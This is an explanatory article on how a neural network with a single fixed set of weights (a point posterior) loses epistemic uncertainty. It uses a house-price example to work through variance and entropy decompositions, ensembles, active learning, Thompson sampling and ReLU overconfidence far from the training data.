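# Predictive uncertainty in neural networks with a single fixed set of weights

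## What is a point posterior over a network's weights?

In Bayesian statistics, which uses probability distributions to describe incomplete knowledge, a point posterior over a neural network's weights is a distribution that puts all its probability on one setting of them. The weights are the many adjustable numbers the network uses to compute an output from an input. Training fits them to a set of examples and usually ends with exactly one value for each weight, which gives the network a point posterior. Such a network can express only part of its predictive uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how far its output may be from the truth, because it leaves out any doubt about whether its weights are the right ones.

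Suppose an estate agency trains a network on 10,000 past sales to predict a house's price from its floor area, age, number of rooms and location. The network predicts 400,000 euros for a certain terraced house. The agency wants to know whether to expect a sale within 10,000 euros of that prediction or only within 100,000, and whether it should trust a prediction for a converted windmill as much.

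### Weights, observation model and posterior

Let $w$ stand for all the weights together, $x$ for the description of a house, $y$ for its price and $D$ for the 10,000 sales. With weights $w$, the network assigns each house a probability distribution over prices, $p(y \mid x, w)$, called the observation model or the likelihood. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) treats neural networks in general this way, with layers that map an input to the parameters of a distribution over outputs. For prices, the distribution is commonly a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the network's output $f(x; w)$.

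The prior, $p(w)$, expresses which weight settings seem plausible before anyone looks at the sales. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

A setting has a high posterior probability if it gave high probability to the prices that buyers actually paid and the prior did not count heavily against it. In a flexible network many different settings pass that test. The prediction for a new house therefore averages the observation model over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability:

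$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This average is the posterior predictive, and its formula follows from the elementary rules of probability. Wilson (2019) argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that averaging distinguishes the Bayesian approach more than the prior or Bayes' rule does.

Suppose only three weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and they predicted 400,000, 440,000 and 360,000 euros for the terraced house. The posterior predictive would then be a mixture of three bell curves centred on those prices. Real networks have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the posterior predictive integral exactly. Even the denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting.

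### How training arrives at one setting

Ordinary training sidesteps the integral and searches for a single good setting, $\hat{w}$. Maximum likelihood picks the weights under which the observed prices were most probable:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation adds $\log p(w)$ to the sum to find the peak of the posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero, the extra term is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, called L2 regularisation or weight decay. Blundell and colleagues note that a Laplace prior gives the L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights.

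Weight decay matches a Gaussian prior exactly only under plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's updates, so weight decay is no longer equivalent to the penalty that a Gaussian prior adds to the loss, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes. The MAP reading is therefore an approximation for many modern networks. This matters little here, because training produces a single setting of the weights either way.

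The decisive step comes afterwards, when the agency uses $\hat{w}$ as if it were certain. The mathematical device for certainty about one value is the Dirac delta, $\delta(w - \hat{w})$, a distribution that is zero everywhere except at $\hat{w}$ and still has total probability one. Its defining property is that integrating any function against it returns the value of the function at that point. Put it in place of the posterior and the integral collapses:

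$$\int p(y \mid x, w)\, \delta(w - \hat{w})\, dw = p(y \mid x, \hat{w}).$$

The right-hand side is the plug-in prediction, the observation model evaluated at a single weight setting. Every ordinary network predicts this way. Wilson therefore describes classical training as approximate Bayesian inference with a delta function as the posterior. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets it the same way, which means that uncertainty about the choice of model counts as zero.

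With finite data and any sensible prior, the true posterior has some width, so the delta is an approximation to it, usually an unstated one. Gal (2019) shows in the lecture slides *Bayesian Deep Learning* that the delta arises when we can choose any distribution over the weights and ask only for the best fit to the training data, because the best distribution then puts all its mass on the maximum-likelihood weights. A better approximation is still possible after MAP training. For example, the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the same $\hat{w}$.

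Whether a point posterior does harm depends on how sharply the true posterior peaks. Wilson grants that it may be a reasonable approximation when the data determine the weights closely. He thinks this is seldom the case for neural networks, because the loss surface has valleys of weight settings that fit the training set about equally well but make different predictions on new inputs.

A yes-or-no question shows the error. Suppose the agency asks whether the house will sell within a month, and the three settings give scores of 2, 5 and −1, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.27. The plug-in prediction uses the most probable setting and gives 0.88. The posterior predictive gives 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.73, even though the average score is exactly 2, the same as the plug-in score. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a comparison of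 clinical prediction models, explains the general reason, which is that the function from scores to probabilities is curved, so the plug-in probability is the median of the posterior's probabilities and not their mean.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Two identical houses on the same street can sell for different prices because one seller was in a hurry. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. If the 10,000 sales include no windmills, many settings of the weights predict similar prices for terraced houses but very different prices for windmills. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word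 "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but could look up the word in a dictionary.

In the posterior predictive, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observation model and epistemic uncertainty from the spread of the posterior. A point posterior has no spread, so the epistemic term vanishes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) classes the uncertainty of such a predictor as purely aleatoric because it uses only one hypothesis. The boundary between the two kinds is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model class and the input features.

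### Squared error and softmax

With a point posterior, all information about uncertainty has to come from the observation model, and the amount it provides depends on the task.

Most price networks minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual price. Under a Gaussian observation model with standard deviation $\sigma$, the negative log-probability of one sale is

$$-\log p(y \mid x, w) = \frac{(y - f(x; w))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

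If $\sigma$ is the same for every house, the second term is a constant and the first is the squared error times a constant, so the best weights don't depend on $\sigma$. An agency that minimises squared error has therefore adopted a Gaussian with a fixed variance, without choosing or estimating that variance.

Weight decay does not bring it back. Take a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ on each weight, add its penalty $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2s^2$ to the sum over $N$ sales, and multiply through by $2\sigma^2/N$. The objective becomes the mean squared error plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, with

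$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{N s^2}.$$

The noise level is now part of the decay strength, which developers usually tune for accuracy. Kendall and Gal (2017) also observe in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that in non-Bayesian networks the noise parameter is "often fixed as part of the model's weight decay, and ignored".

The agency can estimate $\sigma$ later. A program on a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, estimates it for sixty simulated points around a straight line. The program minimises the full expression above over the intercept, the slope and $\sigma$ together, and compares the result with an ordinary least-squares fit. In theory the two lines are the same, so the only gain is an estimate of $\sigma$. For the houses, the agency could use the root mean squared error. Held-out sales, meaning labelled data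 not used to fit the network's main prediction, give a fairer estimate than the training sales.

Suppose the noise standard deviation is 30,000 euros. The agency can then give each predicted price a 95% band of about 59,000 euros either side, but the band is equally wide for the terraced house and the windmill. In the experiments of *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), small networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, also had predictive bands that stayed the same width however far the input lay from the training data. Statisticians call noise variance homoscedastic if it is equal for all inputs and heteroscedastic if it depends on the input. A variance head, an extra output that predicts $\sigma^2(x)$ for each house, makes the noise model heteroscedastic.

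A classifier needs no such addition. Let the agency retrain its network to choose among three price bands. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each band, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The scores depend on the house, so the spread of the probabilities does too. One house may get 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and another 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Kendall and Gal note that, technically, any classification task has input-dependent uncertainty. A plain classifier therefore gives the agency some usable uncertainty, unlike a plain regressor. But the classifier still gives plug-in probabilities, which can mislead badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

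### Measuring stated uncertainty

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If the classifier gave 0.7 to the correct price band, it scores 0.36 on that house; if it gave 0.01, it scores 4.6. The expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones, so misstating them does not improve the score on average. For a regressor, the score depends on the predicted variance as well as the predicted price. With prices in thousands of euros, a prediction that misses by 60 has an NLL of 6.3 if the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ is 30 and 5.5 if $\sigma$ is 60. A network trained with plain squared error does not predict a variance, so one must be supplied before its NLL can be computed.

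A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the houses to which it gives a 70% chance of being in the middle band should be in that band. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. If 100 houses have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and another 100 have 60% for both, the ECE is 0.05. Predictions can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. A classifier that returned the overall share of each band for every house would be well calibrated but useless to a buyer.

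### "Deterministic" and "degenerate"

Researchers call a network deterministic either because its weights are fixed or because it returns a single value with no distribution around it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) makes the second distinction in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separating point-wise outputs from distribution outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg make the first, and their "single deterministic network" category includes models that output full distributions. The price example can take any of four forms, since its weights may or may not be fixed and its output may be a single value or a distribution.

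| | Returns one price | Returns a distribution over prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed weights** | Squared-error network as normally used | Network with a variance head; softmax over price bands |
| **Distribution over weights** | Each weight setting gives one price; the spread comes from the weights alone | Spread comes from the weights and from the noise |

*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) belongs in the lower left cell. Its delta is in the observation model and its weights have a proper posterior, so each weight setting predicts an exact price and all the uncertainty comes from not knowing which setting is right. A point posterior belongs in the upper row.

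Placing probability on isolated points does not by itself remove epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network trained from different random starts, whose predictions the user averages. In Bayesian terms its posterior is a mixture of $M$ deltas, one per copy, and the integral becomes a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

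In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, one copy of the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.51, 0.01 and 0.48, and another gives 0.01, 0.51 and 0.48. The averages are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so the third class has the highest average probability, although neither copy ranked it first. A single delta cannot represent this disagreement between copies.

"Degenerate" here means concentrated on one point. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) uses the word this way and calls a posterior that retains some variance "non-degenerate". *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) uses it slightly more broadly. Swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, and the "degenerate posterior" in that paper spreads its mass evenly over all such rearrangements of one weight setting.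 Because they all compute the same function, this posterior gives the same predictions as a delta at any one of them.

A point posterior is different from a singular posterior and from posterior collapse. Singular learning theory studies models, including neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same distribution over outputs, and the posteriors it calls singular can be broad. In the literature on variational autoencoders, posterior collapse means that the distribution over a network's internal codes for each input falls back to the prior and carries no information about the input. Wilson also describes the posterior over the weights as "collapsing", meaning that it narrows as data accumulate. That narrowing is the legitimate way to reach a point posterior, but ordinary training goes straight to a single point whether the agency has 10,000 sales or fifty.

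## What disappears from a prediction when the weights are fixed?

Two standard formulas measure how much plausible weight settings disagree about a prediction. One splits the variance of the prediction and suits numerical targets such as prices, while the other splits its entropy and suits classes such as price bands. Under a point posterior, which allows only one weight setting, the part of each formula that measures this disagreement is exactly zero for every input.

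### Splitting the variance

For a given house $x$, let $\mu_w$ be the price that the network predicts with weights $w$, and $\sigma^2_w$ the noise variance that its observation model assigns. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of $\mu_w$ over the posterior. The gap between the actual price and $\bar\mu$ has two parts:

$$y - \bar\mu = (y - \mu_w) + (\mu_w - \bar\mu).$$

Square both sides and average, first over prices for a given $w$ and then over $w$. For a given $w$, the part $y - \mu_w$ averages to zero and the part $\mu_w - \bar\mu$ is a constant, so the product of the two drops out. The result is the law of total variance:

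$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2_w] + \mathrm{Var}_w[\mu_w].$$

The total predictive variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the predicted mean across weights. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*.

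In the terraced house example, the three weight settings had probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and predicted 400, 440 and 360 thousand euros. The average is 400, and the variance across settings is 0.3 × 40² + 0.3 × 40² = 960. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30, it adds a variance of 900. The total variance is then 1,860, which gives a standard deviation of about 43,000 euros. A plug-in prediction with the most probable setting is also centred on 400,000 euros, but its standard deviation is 30,000.

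### Splitting the entropy

Variance does not suit unordered classes, so classifiers commonly use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

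Write $p_w(y)$ for the class probabilities with weights $w$ and $\bar p(y)$ for their posterior average, the posterior predictive. Because $\bar p$ is an average over $w$, the average can move outside the sum:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_y \bar p(y) \log \bar p(y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_w \sum_y p_w(y) \log \bar p(y).$$

Now replace $\log \bar p(y)$ by $\log p_w(y) - \log \frac{p_w(y)}{\bar p(y)}$, which is the same number. The sum splits in two:

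$$H[\bar p] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p_w]\big] + \mathbb{E}_w \sum_y p_w(y) \log \frac{p_w(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The total entropy is the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight settings plus the mutual information between the label and the weights. The mutual information is large when individual settings give predictions far from the average prediction. It also measures how much an observer would learn about the weights by seeing the label.

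For the agency's yes-or-no question of whether a house will sell within a month, the three weight settings gave probabilities of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.27, with an average of 0.73. The total entropy is 0.58 nats, the sum of an average entropy of 0.33 and a mutual information of 0.25. The plug-in probability of 0.88 has an entropy of 0.37 nats. Fixing the weights therefore removes the mutual information and also replaces the average entropy with the entropy of one setting, which can be higher or lower than the average.

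For classifiers, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, prefer a version based on variance. It treats each class as a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p_w$ and splits the variance into the average of $p_w(1 - p_w)$ and the variance of $p_w$, both taken across weights. They prefer it because mutual information lacks some properties one would want from a measure of ignorance, such as being highest under complete ignorance.

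### Inserting the delta

Under a point posterior $\delta(w - \hat w)$, every average over $w$ becomes the value at $\hat w$. In particular $\bar\mu = \mu_{\hat w}$ and $\bar p = p_{\hat w}$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_w[\mu_w] = \int (\mu_w - \mu_{\hat w})^2\, \delta(w - \hat w)\, dw = 0,$$

$$\sum_y p_{\hat w}(y) \log \frac{p_{\hat w}(y)}{p_{\hat w}(y)} = 0.$$

Neither line uses any property of the house, so the result is the same, zero, for the terraced house, the windmill and a record with a floor area mistyped as 90,000 square metres.

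Mutual information can also be zero for a particular input under a broad posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that it vanishes whenever the predictive distribution does not depend on the weights. If every plausible setting of the weights gives the terraced house the same probabilities, its mutual information is zero, and that value distinguishes it from the windmill. Under a point posterior, both inputs get zero, so the value cannot distinguish them.

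### The ceiling for an ensemble

A deep ensemble restores some of the missing term, up to a limit. Its posterior puts probability $1/M$ on each of $M$ weight settings, so the average $\bar p(y)$ always contains each member's own probability with weight $1/M$. The ratio $p_m(y)/\bar p(y)$ therefore cannot exceed $M$. Mutual information is an average of logarithms of such ratios, which gives

$$I(y; w) \le \log M.$$

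Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove a slightly sharper bound. The mutual information between a member's identity and the label cannot exceed the entropy of either, so it is at most the logarithm of $M$ or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. That is at most 0.69 nats for two members, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten. An ensemble with no more members than classes reaches the bound only if no two members give any probability to the same class. With $M = 1$ the bound is $\log 1 = 0$, however the developer trained the network.

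The limit also matters for small ensembles. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture in which a fifth of the images were photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of ordinary test images. The paper links this result to the $\log M$ ceiling, but it also describes a failure with a different cause. All members may extrapolate confidently in the same wrong direction and so hardly disagree, and adding members would not help if training leads them all to the same mistake.

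Christensen and colleagues find a tighter constraint when total uncertainty is low. In that case, the average entropy of a finite ensemble's members must exceed the ensemble's mutual information. This result rests on a boundary that they prove for two classes and conjecture for more. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so the constraint applies to more of their inputs. In the image experiments, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose as the ensemble gained members.

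### A line through four points

A model with a single weight allows an exact calculation. Let $x$ be a house's floor area and $y$ its price, both relative to the local average and in convenient units, with

$$y = wx + \text{noise}.$$

The noise has variance 1, the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian around zero with variance 1, and the agency has seen four sales, all at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian. With $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance and $s^2$ for the prior variance, the formula in Gal's slides reduces to

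$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}[w \mid D]} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + 4 = 5,$$

so the posterior variance of $w$ is 0.2. The prices themselves move the centre of the posterior and leave its width unchanged. A new house at $x$ has predictive variance

$$\sigma^2 + x^2\, \mathrm{Var}[w \mid D] = 1 + 0.2x^2.$$

The posterior of a Gaussian model peaks at its mean, so the MAP plug-in prediction has the same centre as the posterior predictive and differs from it only in width.

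| | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from not knowing $w$ | 0.2 | 20 |
| Posterior predictive variance | 1.2 | 21 |
| Plug-in variance | 1 | 1 |
| 95% interval, posterior predictive | ±2.15 | ±8.98 |
| 95% interval, plug-in | ±1.96 | ±1.96 |
| Share of outcomes inside the plug-in interval | 93% | 33% |

The last row averages over the posterior for $w$, assuming that the prior and the noise model are right. Close to the data, the nominal 95% interval is only slightly too narrow. At $x = 10$ it misses two outcomes in three, because the plug-in calculation treats the slope as known, and the prediction error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to $x$. Calibration data from near $x = 1$ would not reveal the problem, since coverage there is almost right.

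More sales shrink the gap, as expected of epistemic uncertainty. With 400 sales at $x = \pm 1$, the posterior variance is 1/401 and the predictive variance at $x = 10$ falls to 1.25, which raises the plug-in interval's coverage there to about 92%.

The entropy decomposition gives the same ranking here. When both distributions are Gaussian, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the noise variance, which is 0.09 nats at $x = 1$ and 1.52 nats at $x = 10$. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) notes that the variance and information measures agree loosely in this nearly Gaussian, constant-noise case, but diverge when predictions have several peaks, heavy tails or strongly varying noise.

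### Two pairs of classifiers

Suppose two equally probable classifiers each predict which of two labels an input has. In the ambiguous case, both classifiers give each label a probability of 50%. In the unfamiliar case, one gives 99% and 1%, and the other gives 1% and 99%. The average prediction is 50/50 and the total entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases.

| | Both 50/50 | 99/1 and 1/99 |
|---|---|---|
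| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of one classifier alone | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The value of 0.64 is close to 0.69, the maximum for two members. The variance decomposition also separates the two cases. The total variance is 0.25 in both, but it comes entirely from $p_w(1 - p_w)$ when both classifiers give 50/50, and almost entirely from disagreement (0.24) when they give opposite answers.

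The bottom row shows the effect of keeping one classifier. In the ambiguous case, the agency loses nothing, because either classifier's prediction reflects the full uncertainty. In the unfamiliar case, it gets a 99% prediction for one label, and the label depends on which classifier it kept. The 99% confidence may therefore reflect an accident of training, such as the random starting weights.

When a single network outputs 50/50, the two labels may be equally likely, or there may be too little training data to tell which is more likely. The output alone does not distinguish these cases. The difference matters to someone who can decline to decide or collect more data first, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that it may not matter to someone who must decide at once.

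### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning means choosing which examples to label next. Suppose the agency can pay for valuations of a few more houses and wants the most informative ones. Depeweg and colleagues show that the expected drop in posterior entropy after seeing a label equals the mutual information between that label and the weights. A score based on this quantity is called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

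In the one-weight example, BALD gives 0.09 nats for a house at $x = 1$ and 1.52 nats for a house at $x = 10$, so the agency should buy the valuation at $x = 10$. That label would cut the predictive variance at $x = 10$ from 21 to 1.95, while a label at $x = 1$ would cut it only to 17.7. A point posterior gives every candidate a score of zero, so BALD cannot rank them.

A developer could rank houses by the entropy of the plug-in prediction instead, but that score is higher for houses with noisy prices even if the network would learn nothing from their labels. Depeweg and colleagues tested a related shortcut on three small simulated problems, comparing selection by a Bayesian network's total entropy with selection by the same network's mutual information over 150 rounds of labelling and five repetitions. On data whose noise varied with the input, the average test log-likelihood (the negative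 of the NLL, so higher is better) was −1.79 with mutual information and −1.92 with total entropy. On a simulated system with complicated random dynamics, it was 1.18 with mutual information and 0.57 with total entropy. On the remaining problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, the scores were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

### Exploring by sampling

Thompson sampling is a method for acting while still learning which action is best. At each step, the decision maker draws one setting of the weights from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if those weights were correct, observes the result and updates the posterior. The decision maker tries actions with uncertain value because some draws make them look best.

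Suppose the agency can advertise each house on one of two websites. The old site has sold 300 of 1,000 houses within a month, and the new one has sold one of five. If all success rates for the new site were equally likely beforehand, its posterior probability of being better than the old site is roughly 42%. Thompson sampling would therefore send the next house to the new site with about that probability, and later houses less often if its results stayed poor.

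With a point posterior, every draw returns the same weights, so Thompson sampling becomes a greedy rule. The plug-in estimates are 30% for the old site and 20% for the new one, so the agency sends every house to the old site and never collects the data that could correct its estimate for the new one. Drawing simulated sales from the observation model would restore some randomness, but it would be unsuitable because it reflects luck in individual sales and would not fade as the agency learned which site was better.

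### Predicting several outcomes together

Many decisions depend on several outcomes at once. For two houses the posterior predictive is

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, D) = \int p(y_1 \mid x_1, w)\, p(y_2 \mid x_2, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

The usual observation model treats the prices as independent once the weights are given, which is why the integrand is a product. The integral is generally not a product, because both houses depend on the same unknown weights. Insert the delta and it becomes one:

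$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, D) = p(y_1 \mid x_1, \hat w)\, p(y_2 \mid x_2, \hat w).$$

Under a point posterior, the errors on different houses are independent. If the agency values ten houses at $x = 10$ for one client, the one-weight model gives their total price a variance of 2,010, of which 10 comes from independent noise and 2,000 from the shared slope. The plug-in variance is 10, from the noise alone. The standard deviations are about 45 and 3. This gap is much larger than for a single house because noise partly cancels across houses and an error in the slope does not.

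*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with a drawing that people may label "rabbit" or "duck". Suppose a network gives each label 50%, and consider the labels that two random people would assign. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. If the network merely lacks data, the two labels will almost certainly match, so the two matching combinations have probability of about 0.5 each.

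The pair of 99/1 and 1/99 classifiers behaves much like the missing-data case. Before any label arrives, their average probability for "rabbit" is 50%. After one person answers "rabbit", Bayes' rule moves nearly all the probability to the classifier that favours "rabbit", and the probability that the next person will agree rises to 98%. A single 50/50 classifier still gives 50% unless someone retrains it.

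Osband and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, a predictor with a small expected loss on individual labels can still lead to actions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a small expected loss on joint predictions leads to nearly optimal actions in any decision problem of the kind they define. With fixed weights, a joint prediction factorises into predictions for single outcomes only under the assumption that the outcomes are independent given the inputs and weights. A network that takes earlier outcomes as part of its input can therefore make dependent predictions with fixed weights.

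### Far from the data

When the weights are fixed, the observation model still supplies some uncertainty, but that uncertainty need not grow on unfamiliar inputs. It stays the same for a regressor with constant noise variance, as the one-weight example showed, and it can shrink toward zero for a common family of classifiers.

ReLU networks use activations that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For these networks, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$ makes the softmax probability of some class tend to 1.

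The proof has three steps.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region every class score is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray from the origin that leaves a region never returns to it. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one of them and stay there.
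3. From that point on, each score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1.

With two classes whose scores differ by $0.5\alpha$, the higher-scoring class has probability 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$.

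The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. "Almost any input" excludes only the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU, and max and average pooling. It assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

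Dividing all scores by a constant, a common calibration method, slows the growth of the gap between them, but the probability still tends to 1. The behaviour also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that classifiers built from radial basis functions, whose response fades with distance from stored training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

They also scaled up random noise images, increasing the factor $\alpha$ until a normally trained network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset. A training method that penalised confidence on noise raised the required factor for most datasets, but the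 networks still reached 99.9%.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict a patient's disease stage from brain scans, past records and time, which has no natural upper limit. They prove that a ReLU classifier with fixed weights becomes overconfident when the date to predict is far from the patient's recorded history. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on visits from 2016 onwards. Using a distribution over the last layer's weights substantially improved the predictions, though these later test sets had only 92 and 11 observations. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove more generally that approximate Gaussian uncertainty over the weights removes this overconfidence.

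*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that common uncertainty scores computed from several ReLU classifiers also settle at fixed values as inputs go to infinity, so a mixture of deltas does not behave like a Gaussian in this respect. Once each member is certain, the scores depend only on how the members' votes split. If five members split three to two, the entropy of their averaged prediction stays at 0.67 nats.

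The theorem does not automatically extend to smooth activations such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

Evidence from realistic shifts is more reassuring. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant, roughly the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, this constant is the overall frequency of each class, and for a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is a wide bell curve. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar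 inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms dominate the output.

The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues scale up the input without limit, while Kang and colleagues change its content within the normal range. Hein and colleagues' experiments show both patterns. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on real digits and 46% on noise images, but their CIFAR-10 classifier still had 82% on noise. When they searched near the noise images for the inputs with the highest confidence, average confidence rose to 100% for every normally trained network. Kang and colleagues also found that adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network, do not follow the drift, and they cannot fully explain when a user can rely on it.

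## Is the missing uncertainty zero, or only left out of the calculation?

A point posterior gives every input an epistemic uncertainty of zero. Zero is nearly correct if the true posterior has become so narrow that all plausible weight settings make the same prediction. Otherwise the uncertainty is real and the plug-in calculation omits it. Statistical theory gives conditions under which posteriors become that narrow, but large networks usually don't meet them.

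### When a posterior narrows to a point

The classical result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As the number $n$ of independent observations grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood weights:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat w,\ \tfrac{1}{n}F^{-1}\big).$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the best weights. The posterior variance shrinks like $1/n$ and the width like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that:

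- the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow;
- different weight settings give different predictions, so there is a unique best setting;
- the log-likelihood is smooth and $F$ is positive definite, so the fit worsens in every direction away from the best setting;
- the prior does not rule out the neighbourhood of that setting.

If the observation model is wrong, the posterior still narrows under similar conditions, but it narrows around the best setting the model allows, and that setting may predict badly.

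The one-weight price model meets all four conditions. With $n$ sales at $x = \pm 1$, the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, and the plug-in prediction omits a variance of $x^2/(n+1)$. The omitted variance falls to a tenth of the noise variance after nine sales for a house at $x = 1$, but only after 999 sales for a house at $x = 10$. The same point estimate can therefore be a good substitute for the posterior at one input and a poor one at another.

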